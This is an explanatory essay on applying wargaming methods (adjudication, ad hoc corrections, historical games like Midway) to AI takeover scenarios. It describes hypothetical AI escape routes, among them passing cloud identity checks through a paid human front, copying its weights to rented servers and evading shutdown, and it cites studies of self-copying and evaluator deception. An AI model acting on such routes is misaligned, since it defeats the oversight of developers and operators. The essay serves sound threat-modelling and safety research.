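# Stress-testing AI takeover scenarios with methods from professional wargaming

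## What are wargames and AI takeover scenarios?

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions for opposing sides, and those decisions shape what happens next. Armed forces have used wargames for two centuries to train officers and look for weaknesses in plans, and businesses, emergency services and aid organisations now use them too. An AI takeover scenario is a step-by-step account of how artificial intelligence systems could escape human control and gain decisive power over people. Some researchers have begun to play such scenarios as games, with one group acting for the AI and another for the companies and governments that try to contain it. A game is attractive because someone other than the scenario's author runs the defence, whereas in a written scenario the author chooses both sides' moves.

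### The parts of a wargame

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, a manual for newcomers, defines wargames by three elements: players make decisions, face an obstacle, and have to respond to the consequences. The obstacle is usually an active opponent, but it can also be scarce resources, poor information or a difficult negotiation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) puts more emphasis on the opponent and treats adversarial play as perhaps the key characteristic of the method. It quotes William McCarty Little of the US Navy, who in 1912 attributed the power of wargames to "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room".

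Players usually work in teams named by colour. The blue team plays the defending side, or the side whose plan is under test. The red team plays the adversary or attacks the assumptions in a plan; in an AI takeover game, it plays the AI. A white cell runs the game and adjudicates by issuing rulings on what each player's action achieves. Organisations differ in how they use these names. The UK Ministry of Defence reserves white for diplomats, humanitarians and political bodies, and it distinguishes the "red cell", which plays the enemy, from the "red team", which looks for flaws in plans. NATO Allied Command Transformation prefers to name each team after the country or group it represents instead of using colours.

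One turn of a simple game shows how these parts fit together. Suppose that Blue must seize a bridge 700 paces away, and that Red has infantry in a wood beside the road, hidden from Blue. Blue orders a cavalry squadron to ride for the bridge, and Red orders the infantry to fire as soon as the cavalry comes within range. Both hand their written orders to the white cell, which in a game this small is a single umpire. The umpire looks up how far cavalry can ride over open ground in the two minutes that a turn represents, and moves the squadron that distance, 400 paces. The squadron is now within range of the infantry, so the umpire rolls dice, consults a table of losses, and rules that the volley has killed several riders and halted the rest.

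After that ruling, Blue's map shows infantry in the wood and a weakened squadron 300 paces short of the bridge. Blue cannot take the order back and has to choose its next move from there. If the umpire had ruled that the volley missed, the squadron could have reached the bridge on the next turn, and the rest of the battle would have gone differently.

The movement rate in this example comes from Kriegsspiel (German for "wargame"), the first such game that an army adopted as a serious tool. Georg Leopold von Reisswitz, a Prussian nobleman, built an early version for the royal family in 1812. His son, a junior officer, added accurate maps and an umpire who carried out the players' written orders. In 1824 the son demonstrated the game to General von Müffling, chief of the Prussian General Staff, who recommended it to the whole army. Foreign armies took a wide interest only after Prussia defeated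 France in 1870–71. In the years that followed, Prussian officers began to argue in print about how far rules should bind the umpire, and wargamers still haven't fully settled the question.

### Simulations, tabletop exercises and the purpose of a game

A computer simulation is a model that runs forward in time. A wargame can include one, as the cavalry example includes a table of losses, but a simulation alone is not a wargame. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review of Pentagon wargaming by the US Congress's audit office, separates wargames from modelling and simulation, which mainly produce quantitative results, and from military exercises, which move real forces. NATO Allied Command Transformation classes an event as simulation-assisted analysis, not a wargame, if an automated system makes the decisions, however many times it runs. On that definition, an exercise in which every player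 is a language model is not a wargame, even if it has teams, turns and an umpire.

An analyst can rerun a simulation with one number changed and see what difference it made. A wargame can't be rerun as cleanly, because people choose differently each time and returning players remember the previous game. But a wargame includes an opponent who may do something the simulation's programmer never thought of.

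Tabletop exercises are harder to separate from wargames. A tabletop exercise is a structured discussion of a scenario, and the players' choices may or may not change events. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide for US emergency planners, describes a basic kind in which the scenario stays constant while a facilitator presents problems to the group. In more advanced versions, pre-scripted messages change the scenario during play, and the players' decisions can also affect it. GAO adds to the confusion by using "tabletop exercise" for a type of structured wargame.

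So an event's label is a poor guide to what it can test. A better guide is whether the players' decisions affect what happens next. Imagine an exercise for officials in which the third message announces that an AI system has copied itself out of a laboratory. If that message arrives regardless of what the officials did in the first two rounds, the exercise can show a good deal about how they would respond to an escape, but it provides no evidence about whether they could have prevented one.

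A wargame's purpose matters as much as its format. Francis McHugh, in a 1966 US Naval War College text that the UK Ministry of Defence still quotes, advised designers to aim a game mainly at one of two goals: giving commanders experience of making decisions, or giving them information for decisions. Training games serve the first goal and analytic games the second. The same game can serve both, as the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit showed between 1942 and 1945. Its players acted as convoy escort commanders and saw the table through a screen that restricted their view, while the staff hid the tracks of the German submarines. The early games indicated that the submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships instead of attacking from outside the convoy, which proved correct. The unit also used its games to teach officers about to go on escort duty.

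Training and analysis are hard to tell apart in AI takeover games, because people can mistake a vivid experience for a finding. A game that leaves a minister better prepared for a crisis has succeeded as training, even if its scenario was far-fetched. To count as analysis, a game also needs at least a record of what the players decided and why the white cell ruled as it did.

### Loss of control, takeover and threat models

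The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system is running beyond anybody's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The second condition matters more. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files against instructions has misbehaved, but control is not lost in this sense if somebody can switch it off and restore the backup.

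Other definitions set different thresholds for loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a much lower threshold, under which developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Safety Report's wording but bases its emergency response framework on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", presumably because responders can do something only in the former case. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that existing definitions differed so much that they proposed degrees of loss of control instead. These differences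 matter to a game designer because two white cells using different definitions could watch identical play and disagree about whether the AI has won.

Researchers also distinguish passive from active loss of control. In the passive form, people gradually hand over important decisions, out of trust or competitive pressure, until they can no longer take them back. In the active form, AI systems evade or oppose oversight. Takeover scenarios usually concern the active form, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that discussions of "loss of control" typically refer to takeover by capable, misaligned systems. But loss of control can occur without takeover. A system that has copied itself onto servers nobody can find is outside human control, but it does not rule anyone. A takeover scenario has to explain how AI systems get from that position to decisive power over people, and the gap is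 often large.

A threat model specifies who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, under which conditions and against which defences. AI developers already use threat modelling to anticipate misuse of their systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A scenario might describe an AI that escapes in March and hides in the cloud. A threat model would specify that a system with permission to run code on its developer's servers could rent computing power elsewhere, provided that it gets past the cloud company's identity check and nobody reviews the payments in time. This detail lets critics examine individual defences, such as the identity check.

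### The usual links in a takeover scenario

Most takeover scenarios need the same five things: a capable system, aims that differ from its operators' aims, an opportunity to act, a gain in resources, and a human response that fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers the first three under the headings of capability, propensity and deployment environment.

The relevant capabilities include making and carrying out long plans, deceiving people, recognising tests, evading monitoring, and creating working copies of oneself. Experts disagree on which combination would be enough. In February 2026 the Safety Report judged that AI systems did not yet have these abilities at the necessary level. But it noted that the length of task agents could complete on their own had been doubling about every seven months, so that judgement would soon need updating. By July, Casper and Mindermann (2026),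 who helped lead the writing of the Singapore document, described capabilities and behaviour that undermine control as a major practical challenge to safety testing.

Capability alone gives an AI system no reason to resist its operators. Someone could instruct it to, but most scenarios rely on misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers or users intend. Misalignment can arise because the training goal was a poor proxy for the intended one. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right without improving the answers. Misalignment can also arise because a system learns the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. These are small failures, and showing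 how they could lead to a system that pursues power takes a further argument, which scenarios do not always include.

Opportunity depends on where people deploy the system. The Safety Report considers how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, what the system can reach (such as the internet or cloud computing), and what it has permission to do, such as run code or move money. A local failure then becomes a wider one if the system gains resources, such as computing power, money, copies of itself or human helpers. Researchers have seen parts of this step in the laboratory. In one study, experimenters presented files to a model as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the model copied them to new servers.

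Finally, the human response has to fail. People may not notice in time, they may notice but disagree about what to do, or they may find that switching the system off would also switch off something they need. Many sceptics doubt this link, arguing that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour and stop it. Laboratory tests of a model help least here, because this link concerns governments, companies and frightened people more than software.

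Because every link has to hold, a story can be convincing at each step and still be improbable as a whole. If, for illustration, each of the five links had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, the chance of the complete chain would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 33 per cent. But a scenario describes only one route, and there may be several. If three independent routes each had those odds, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 70 per cent. Real routes would share links, since they might start from the same system with the same aims, so the answer would fall somewhere between the two figures. Nobody knows the true numbers for any of these links, and disagreement about them is a large part of why some experts find human extinction plausible while others dismiss the idea.

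### No answer key

A wargame about a future war has no known correct answer to check its result against, and wargamers are fairly open about this. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that a game can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable. Wargamers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in the United States likewise reject inferring what will happen in real life from how one game ended. *War Gamers' Handbook*, a US Naval War College guide by Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues, lists the lack of criteria for judging whether a game is flawed among the obstacles to scholarship in the field.

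Famous successes change this less than one might hope. Admiral Nimitz said in 1950 that so many officers at the Naval War College had played out the war with Japan "in so many different ways" that only the kamikaze attacks came as a surprise. The games prepared the officers well, but they covered a great many possible wars, and before 1941 nobody could have known which one to expect. The Western Approaches unit was in a better position because its war was already under way, so it could check its theory against events at sea.

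Takeover scenarios are harder to test than either. No AI takeover has happened, so there is no past case to compare them with, and a real one might leave nobody able to check the forecasts. Researchers can test some steps separately, such as whether a model can pass a cloud company's identity check, but they cannot run the whole scenario to see how it ends. If a critic shows that one step would fail, the author can add an assumption that restores it, and a defender whose safeguard fails in a game can do the same.

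## What separates an ad hoc fix from a fair correction?

An ad hoc fix is a change made only to save a scenario or plan from a bad result, with no independent support. A fair correction rests on evidence or rules that do not depend on which side it helps. It can also rescue a scenario, for example when the author left out an assumption or the umpire made a wrong ruling. The two kinds of change can look identical during a game. Philosophers of science have worked on a version of this problem since the 1930s, because scientists also add assumptions to save their theories.

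### Popper and Lakatos on rescuing a theory

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. He thought psychoanalysis failed this standard. If one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another jumps in to save it, a Freudian can attribute the first act to a repressed urge and the second to the same urge, redirected, so neither act could count against the theory. Popper concluded that observations support a theory only if they come from attempts to refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes his requirement for such attempts, that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand".

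Popper also knew that a failed prediction seldom has only one possible cause. To predict where a planet will be, an astronomer needs Newton's laws, a list of the other bodies pulling on the planet, and a working telescope. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit in the early nineteenth century, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was disturbing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper approved of this correction because the new assumption, combined with Newton's equations, implied a position for the missing planet. Astronomers could have looked there and found nothing, but in 1846 they found Neptune.

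Popper thought Marxists had handled failure worse. They had predicted that capitalism would destroy itself and that revolution would come first in the most developed economies. When neither happened, they could blame counter-revolutionaries for capitalism's survival, without specifying what the counter-revolutionaries had done or what else should follow if the explanation were true. Popper called such an addition ad hoc because it yields no new prediction that could fail.

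Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher in Popper's department at the London School of Economics, thought this too hard on working scientists. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, a 1973 talk for the BBC, he argued that scientists "have thick skins" and that when facts contradict a theory, they normally invent a way to rescue it or turn to another problem. He therefore judged a whole series of versions of a theory, which he called a research programme. Its supporters protect a "hard core" of central claims and freely change the auxiliary assumptions around it.

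The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* sets out Lakatos's two conditions for a healthy research programme. Each new version must predict something that earlier versions and rival theories did not, and some of those predictions must come true. Lakatos called a programme that meets both conditions progressive and any other degenerating. His favourite example of progress was Edmond Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet seventy-two years ahead. In a degenerating programme, people invent new assumptions only to absorb facts they already know.

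A rescue can be fair and still be false. Mercury's orbit also drifted in a way Newton's laws could not explain. Another unseen body would have accounted for the drift, but astronomers never found one, and Einstein eventually explained it. Lakatos thought astronomers had been right to keep Newton's theory in the meantime. He did not consider it dishonest to stay with even a degenerating programme, as long as its supporters kept the record public.

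Astronomers observe where Uranus is, but in a wargame an umpire decides how many bombs hit a ship, often using a table that may be wrong. Popper recognized that observations can be unreliable too, and he compared accepting one to a jury's verdict, which people reach under agreed rules and a court can later quash. Wargamers also need a way to overturn bad rulings, but the person with the power to do so may have a stake in the result.

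### The game before Midway

In early May 1942, the Japanese navy wargamed its plan to capture Midway, an atoll in the central Pacific, and destroy the American aircraft carriers that came to defend it. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who had championed the plan, hosted the game aboard the battleship *Yamato*. The chief umpire, Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, was Yamamoto's chief of staff, so he was ruling on his own superior's plan.

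The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!*, an article by its curator Rob Doane, recounts the best-known incident. The player for the American side sent land-based bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and got nine hits, enough to sink *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki overruled him and allowed only three, so *Akagi* survived. *Kaga* still sank, but it reappeared in a game about the next operation, against New Caledonia and Fiji. (Hanson (2016), in *Improving Operational Wargaming*, a monograph from the US Army's staff college, says *Akagi* returned instead.) In the actual battle a month later, American aircraft wrecked both ships and two more carriers.

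Doane nevertheless defends Ugaki. The bombers in the game were attacking from high altitude, and in the real battle B-17s from Midway attacked the Japanese carriers and hit nothing. Cox (2017), in *Battle of Midway*, a US Navy history page, reports that the B-17s dropped more than 320 bombs on Japanese ships without a hit. Dive-bombers from the American carriers did the decisive damage. High-altitude bombers of the time could not reliably hit a warship manoeuvring at speed, so Ugaki's three hits, though still too many, were closer to the truth than the umpire's nine.

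Doane also questions whether the incident happened as told. No records of the game survive, and Doane traces the story to a single eyewitness, Mitsuo Fuchida, who commanded *Akagi*'s air group and co-wrote a 1951 book that criticised the Japanese high command. Fuchida was unreliable on other matters. He wrote that Japanese aircraft were on deck and minutes from launching when the dive-bombers arrived, but official records show they were still in their hangars. He also falsely claimed to have attended the Japanese surrender aboard USS *Missouri*.

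Historians disagree about how much this discredits him. Parshall (2010), in *Reflecting on Fuchida, or "A Tale of Three Whoppers"*, attacked his reliability. Bennett (2013), in *Research & Debate*, called Parshall's work unsound, and Polmar (2017), in *Commentary*, sided with Bennett, though a key point of their dispute was Fuchida's account of Pearl Harbor. Fuchida's co-author, Masatake Okumiya, may have been a second witness. He was an umpire at the game, and Hanson identifies him as the one whose ruling Ugaki cut. Hanson considers him hardly impartial, but Okumiya would have known what the dice showed.

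Cox's account on the US Navy's page doesn't mention dice. In it, the officer playing the Americans did exactly what their commander, Admiral Nimitz, later did, with results close to the real ones. The umpire ruled his actions "impossible" and reversed the Japanese losses. This is probably a separate incident from the dice episode, because Hanson describes both. In Hanson's account, the American carriers appeared earlier than expected on the Japanese flank and badly damaged the Japanese carriers. An umpire then moved the American ships away and replayed the turn, despite tearful pleas from the player. Hanson takes the pleas from Masataka Chihaya, a Japanese source other than Fuchida. This ruling is much harder to defend than Ugaki's, since in June the American carriers attacked from about the same place at about the same time.

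### A sound ruling and an unexamined plan

Even if Ugaki was right about the bombers, the game had still put American aircraft over the Japanese carriers, and correcting the number of hits did not show what would happen if the next aircraft were dive-bombers. Hanson similarly argues that the correction may have been well justified, but that the planners should not have dismissed the possibility of an air attack.

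They soon had new evidence. On 8 May, four days after the game ended, American aircraft badly damaged the carrier *Shokaku* with three bombs in the Battle of the Coral Sea. On 25 May planners met aboard *Yamato* for a second game, where the admiral who had commanded at the Coral Sea gave a detailed report. Hanson finds no indication that anyone re-examined the Midway plan as a result.

Yamamoto did raise the danger at the end of the early May game, when he asked what the carriers would do if the American fleet ambushed them after their aircraft had left to attack Midway. Minoru Genda, the carrier force's air officer, replied with a motto that means roughly "We'll wipe them out". Yamamoto was not satisfied, and ordered Admiral Nagumo, who commanded the carriers, to hold back half of his level bombers, armed with torpedoes to attack ships. But the order came too late for the players to test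 whether Nagumo would keep to it under pressure. On the morning of the battle, Cox recounts, Nagumo began rearming his reserve for another strike on Midway before he knew that American carriers were nearby.

The same navy had handled a bad result much better eight months earlier, when it let the ruling stand and tested a revised plan in another game. In its September 1941 game of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the red team's patrols found the approaching force, and the defenders disrupted both waves of the attack and sank two Japanese carriers. According to Hanson, the staff then changed the plan so that the carriers would approach from the north and make their final dash at night, to reduce the chance of detection. When they played it again, the attack succeeded, though the attackers lost one carrier and fifty aircraft.

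### Four tests of a fair correction

Popper's and Lakatos's arguments, together with these games, suggest four questions to ask about any change to a ruling, plan or scenario:

1. Was the rule fixed before the result? This is Popper's demand for criteria laid down beforehand.
2. Does independent evidence support the change? The evidence must come from somewhere other than the result that the change explains away. Astronomers inferred Neptune from the orbit of Uranus, but they confirmed it by seeing the planet.
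3. Would the change apply if it hurt the other side? Philosophers of science had less need of this question, because planets do not play against each other. An umpire who discounts one team's lucky dice should discount the other team's too.
4. Does the change expose the scenario to new tests? This is Lakatos's condition that a new version must predict something new.

Adding up the answers to get a score would be a mistake. People often discover that a rule is bad only when it produces an absurd result, so a change can come after the result and still be fair. Hanson reports that many wargame theorists accept that an umpire may correct a gross error, as long as the controllers document the change and the reason for it. Good evidence may be enough to justify a single ruling, but if the change leads to no new test, nobody has learned whether the plan works.

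Ugaki changed the result after seeing it, and no account mentions an earlier rule that limited hits by high-altitude bombers. The evidence supports his number better than his reasons. According to the Naval War College Museum, he doubted that the Americans would be so aggressive and trusted the carriers to defend themselves. But the B-17 crews did attack in June, and they missed because bombing from that height was inaccurate, not because of the carriers' defenses.

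We cannot know whether Ugaki would have cut nine Japanese hits on an American carrier to three. Fuchida recalled that every operation in the games went through "without the slightest difficulty", in large part because Ugaki kept setting aside the umpires' rulings. If so, his corrections consistently favored the Japanese side, but this again rests on Fuchida's account.

Ugaki's change also led to no new test, and bringing *Kaga* back erased even the loss he had accepted. Refloating a ship can be legitimate in an exercise meant for practice. The umpires of Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise, refloated a sunken fleet to meet their remaining training objectives. But a staff that brings *Kaga* back cannot also use the games as evidence that Japan could take Midway and still have the carriers it needed for Fiji.

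### Two rescues in arguments about AI takeover

In a hypothetical takeover game, the AI tries to rent computing power, and the white cell rules that it fails the cloud company's identity check. The scenario's author objects that the AI would find another way.

This objection has some merit. A capable opponent has more options than anyone can list, and an amateur who plays a chess grandmaster can expect to lose without knowing which moves will decide the game. But the amateur expects to lose because the grandmaster has a record of wins, and there is no such record for AI takeovers. The author also has no evidence about this particular check, and did not write down a second route before the ruling. The author probably wouldn't accept "the defenders find another way" from a blue team that had just lost track of the AI, either.

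The worst problem is that the reply works against every possible ruling. Whether the company checks identities or reviews payments, the AI gets around it. The author is like the Freudian who can explain the behavior of both men at the water. People disagree about whether published scenarios depend on replies of this kind.

The author can turn the rescue into a fair correction by specifying the AI's other way to get an account. Suppose the AI pays a contractor to open one under the contractor's own name. The white cell can now ask where the money comes from, and the blue team can look for newly opened accounts that all run the same software. Outside the game, researchers could hire people to open such accounts, with the company's permission, and count how many its staff caught. If the staff caught nearly all of them, the author would have to drop this route, just as astronomers dropped the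 planet they had proposed to explain Mercury's orbit. The extra conditions also make the scenario less probable, and the author should estimate by how much.

Now suppose the white cell rules the other way, and the AI is running on rented servers. A sceptic on the blue team answers that someone would switch it off. At first this has better support than the author's reply, since operators shut down faulty software every day. But those shutdowns are an easier case than the one in the game, because ordinary faulty software does not pay its own bills or hide, and the operator usually knows which machine it is on.

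The sceptic has not specified in advance who would act or how soon, so they can always change who "someone" is. If the laboratory hesitates, they can say the cloud company will step in, and if the company hesitates, they can say the government will. A sceptic who relies on an unnamed person also has little ground to object when the author relies on an unnamed copy of the AI that survives the shutdown.

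A fair version might be that the cloud company's duty engineer can suspend any account within thirty minutes of an alert, without asking the customer. The company could test this by placing a harmless program on twenty accounts, raising an alert at three in the morning on a public holiday, and counting the minutes taken and the copies the engineer missed. A failed drill would count against the sceptic. If the engineer found all twenty copies in time, the author would have to explain how the AI avoided setting off an alert. Sceptics' rescues will often be easier to test than authors', because they concern people and procedures that already exist, so sceptics have less excuse for keeping them vague.

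## Who decides what happens in a wargame, and by what rules?

When the AI in a takeover game pays a contractor to open a cloud account, somebody has to decide whether the plan works. Wargamers classify methods of adjudication by how much they leave to judgement. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules determine the result, often with dice. In free adjudication, a referee decides from experience. In semi-rigid adjudication, the referee applies the rules but can adjust or overrule the result, as Ugaki did before Midway.

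The Prussian army tried to write rigid rules for calculating the outcomes of engagements, but according to *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017), semi-rigid and free games became more popular as wargaming spread. Most games now mix the methods. opanalytics.ca's *Adjudication*, a set of notes for an Australian military course, describes a game that uses fixed rules for how fast a unit can move, an umpire's judgement for events the rules don't cover, and general agreement for the result of a political action.

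### One order under three kinds of ruling

Suppose the red team orders that a freelance programmer be paid $2,000 to open a cloud account in her own name, and that the account then be used to rent fifty servers for two weeks. The blue team has a standing order for the cloud company's staff to review any new account that spends more than $10,000 in a week, and fifty servers will cost more than that.

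In a rigid game, the designer writes a table of odds before play. One row covers real people with genuine papers and gives Red a 75 per cent chance of keeping the account. The umpire rolls a number from 1 to 100, gets 82, and rules that the company closes the account. The umpire has used very little judgement, but the designer used a good deal in choosing 75. As opanalytics.ca notes about the strength values on board-game pieces, fixed numbers only move the need for good judgement from the adjudicator to the designer. The umpire also had to pick the row, and that choice may matter more than the dice if another row, for people who front for somebody else, gives Red a 30 per cent chance.

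Rigid rules can also work without dice. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) gives the example of a naval gun that fires 100 rounds, each with a 25 per cent chance of hitting. A deterministic rule awards 25 hits every time. Using the average works tolerably well for 100 shells, but badly when Red has a 75 per cent chance of getting a single account, because Red either gets it or doesn't. The designer would have to round 75 per cent up to certain success, and the players would never see the plan fail.

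In a semi-rigid game, the umpire rolls the same 82 but notices that Red's move falls on a holiday weekend. She rules that the staff close the account three days late, which gives the AI three days of computing. This is sensible, but if she looks for such details only when the dice go against Red, she is no longer bound by the table. The UK Ministry of Defence also warns that umpires who pull extreme results towards the average can hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck.

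In a free game, the white cell decides outcomes by judgment rather than from a table. If a former fraud investigator on the white cell thinks the company would leave the account alone until a payment failed, that becomes the ruling. She can decide what was possible, what happened and what the blue team finds out about it.

*War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) records a talk by Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication for the US Naval War College's games. He argued that experts follow rules too, but the rules are in their heads and vary with their experience. When a game has two moves a day, his experts have about two hours for adjudication, and in one large game the players submitted an average of 683 orders per move. The adjudicators sort these, look for places where the two sides meet, and try to turn all the orders into a coherent story.

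Whatever the method, the white cell also has to choose between open and closed adjudication. In closed adjudication, it confers in private and sends each team its results. In open adjudication, the players defend their actions in front of one another and help settle the outcome. This lets them catch the white cell's mistakes, but Blue would learn about the programmer by being in the room. The Naval Postgraduate School tried a compromise in a game called Distributed Lethality. Adjudicators first reviewed the orders in private, then used them to lead a discussion between the two sides.

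### Matrix games and estimative probability

A matrix game, a format Chris Engle invented, gives open adjudication a set procedure. It has no table of results. A player announces an action and gives reasons why it should succeed, often limited to the best three. Opponents give reasons why it should fail. The umpire weighs the arguments, sets a probability and rolls dice, and everybody must accept the result.

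For the cloud account, Red might argue that the programmer is a real person, that $2,000 is an ordinary fee, and that she has no reason to ask who the client is. Blue might answer that new customers seldom rent fifty servers, that the bill will trigger a review, and that the programmer may go to the police once she sees what the servers are doing. The umpire settles on 60 per cent. Everyone has heard the reasons, which is a large improvement on a private ruling, but the procedure doesn't determine how much weight each reason gets, so a more eloquent red team will probably get better odds for the same plan.

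Estimative probability uses the group's estimate of how likely an event is instead of the umpire's. The white cell first words the question so that everybody estimates the same thing, such as the chance that the account stays open for the full two weeks. Each participant writes down a percentage without consulting the others, and they all reveal their numbers at once. If the numbers are 20, 55, 60, 65 and 70, the white cell takes the median and rolls dice to give the event a 60% chance of happening. It also records the range, 20 to 70, and asks whoever gave the lowest and highest numbers for their reasons.

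Writing the numbers in silence stops a junior participant from copying a senior one. The median stops one extreme estimate from moving the result: if the lowest number had been 1 instead of 20, the mean would have fallen from 54 to about 50, but the median would still be 60. However, the median can also discount the only participant who knows the subject. If the 20 came from the fraud investigator and the others were guessing, her number was better than the median, and an analyst would have only the recorded spread as a hint. The white cell also keeps some discretion, because it chooses the panel and words the question. Asking whether Red can open the account, rather than keep it for two weeks, would produce much higher numbers.

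### Adjudicators as players

An adjudicator of a fight between two tank companies can draw on ballistics and a long record of similar fights. In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) considers games about situations with no such record. His example is information warfare during a regional nuclear conflict, and there have been few, if any, such conflicts. The adjudicators of such a game decide what could happen, what does happen, and what each team gets to know, but they understand the situation no better than the players do. Downes-Martin asks why the white cell's advisers aren't playing if they really are better informed. He concludes that adjudicators are the dominant players in these games rather than impartial controllers, because they make up the rules during play.

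A white cell can shape the outcome of a game without seeming to decide anything, as one Cold War game shows. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied the archives of American wargames to learn why officials hold back from using nuclear weapons. In one of the few games where a team did use them, the players acting for the Soviet Union had submitted a pre-emptive strike as a contingency order, and the controllers put it into effect before the players had a chance to give the order itself. When Pauly described this at the 2022 forum, a participant objected that the controllers should have asked the team whether it wanted to go ahead, because drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. A historian who counted only outcomes would record this game as evidence that players will use nuclear weapons.

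Downes-Martin trusts the players' decisions no more than the rulings. He cites psychological research that found people are bad at predicting what they would do with different information, so a minister's choice in a game is weak evidence of what the same minister would do in a crisis. Beliefs are more stable, and people often keep them despite contrary evidence. He therefore wants analysts to study the reasons behind decisions more than the decisions themselves.

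Asking people for their reasons is not enough, because they also make up explanations for their choices and sincerely believe them. Downes-Martin proposes that every team, including the white cell, write down each turn what message it meant to send and what it thinks the others are trying to achieve. Suppose Blue cuts the AI's internet access as a routine precaution, and Red takes this as the first step of a shutdown and speeds up its escape. Comparing the two teams' notes would reveal the misunderstanding, regardless of how the white cell ruled on the escape.

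Nobody has tested this proposal very thoroughly. *Adjudication* (Downes-Martin, 2011), an earlier conference paper, describes a 2009 nuclear game that collected such notes from the players, but the game's designers did not treat the adjudicators as players to be studied. Downes-Martin also hypothesizes that beliefs carry over from a game to real life, but he supports this with general psychology instead of comparisons between games and later events.

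His case against the impartial referee is stronger, and it applies directly to AI takeover. A white cell could at least ask its members before play how likely they think a takeover is, and keep their answers with the game's record. It could also rotate adjudicators between turns or between repeated games, so that one person's beliefs don't influence every ruling. Rotation makes rulings less consistent, since a new referee may reject a trick that the last one allowed. A log of earlier rulings and the reasons for them would help.

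### Rulings that skip a step

Umpires can also lose track of what they have assumed. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study by the research organisation CNA and the Naval War College, catalogues the ways military games fail. In an appendix, Robert Rubel of the War College describes the "hand wave", in which umpires allow something that breaks the rules or the laws of physics because they are working too abstractly. For example, they might let a Marine brigade meet its stored equipment at sea, although nobody has shown that this can be done. Senior officials who read the game report are unlikely to notice the assumption.

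"The AI copies itself to the rented servers" could easily be a hand wave, because it doesn't specify how large the files are, how long they take to send or whether the servers have the right chips. "The company shuts it down" leaves out just as much in Blue's favor. Weuve and colleagues count it as an error when a controller allows unrealistic play and also when a controller prevents realistic play.

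Rubel accepts some hand waves, particularly in games about technology that does not exist yet, but only if umpires record their major assumptions. Analysts can then trace an outcome to the assumptions behind it and refuse to draw a conclusion from that outcome. For the copying step, the umpire might write: "Assumes one terabyte of files, a line that carries one gigabit per second, and no limit on outgoing traffic." One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so the transfer would take 8,000 seconds, or about two and a quarter hours. The blue team could then argue, for example, that somebody would notice that much traffic leaving the building.

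Skipping ahead in time can hide even more. Military games have to finish on schedule, so the director often jumps forward, and the white cell assumes the decisions that players would have made in between. Rubel complains that the game then becomes a story told by the umpires. A takeover game that jumps from the AI's first escape to a world with a million copies of it skips the part that sceptics most want to see. Rubel's remedy is to let some games stop before meeting all their objectives and to schedule another that starts where the last one ended.

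### Experts, rank and appeals

Pellegrino calls the quarrels that follow a free ruling "SME-on-SME violence", after the military abbreviation for subject matter experts. Players who receive a result that contradicts their experience decide that the adjudicators are incompetent, and the adjudicators, who have seen both sides' orders, think much the same of the players. Both groups have mostly peacetime experience, and Pellegrino doubted that anyone could really tell him how to repel twenty bombers from the sea. Experts on the same panel can also disagree. Jeff Appleget of the Naval Postgraduate School told the forum that a panel that cannot reach decisions quickly may seriously disrupt the schedule, and he recommends testing the panel in a rehearsal.

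Agreement is no better if it comes from deference. The UK Ministry of Defence describes a game commissioned by FMC Corporation, an American maker of armoured vehicles, about a merger its chief executive favoured. The players found that a different merger would be better. The chief executive kept demanding that they think again, but they replayed the game several times with different assumptions and got the same answer. When he finally asked why nobody had told him the idea was dumb, an employee replied, "Because it was your idea, boss." The company had been discussing the merger for over two years.

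Before Midway, senior Japanese officers believed they could ignore an American fleet on their flank. Downes-Martin thinks the designers and analysts of their wargame failed to challenge this belief because the officers who held it were so senior. *Your Boss, Players, and Sponsor* (Downes-Martin, 2014) warns that sponsors, senior players and the game director's own superiors often try to influence a game's design, even during play. Secret estimates protect a panel from a domineering member, but not from a sponsor who picks the panel or ignores its median estimate. To guard against that, a game needs someone outside the sponsor's chain of command who can object on the record.

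Comparing several adjudication techniques helps guard against both quarrels and deference. The white cell could put the cloud account question to the table, a panel and a second expert who has not heard the first. If all three favour Red, the ruling probably does not depend on the method, though they may share a mistake. If they differ, the white cell has to find out whether the ruling is load-bearing, meaning that reversing it could change the game's conclusion. There is no time to check 683 orders this way, but a takeover game may have only five or six load-bearing rulings.

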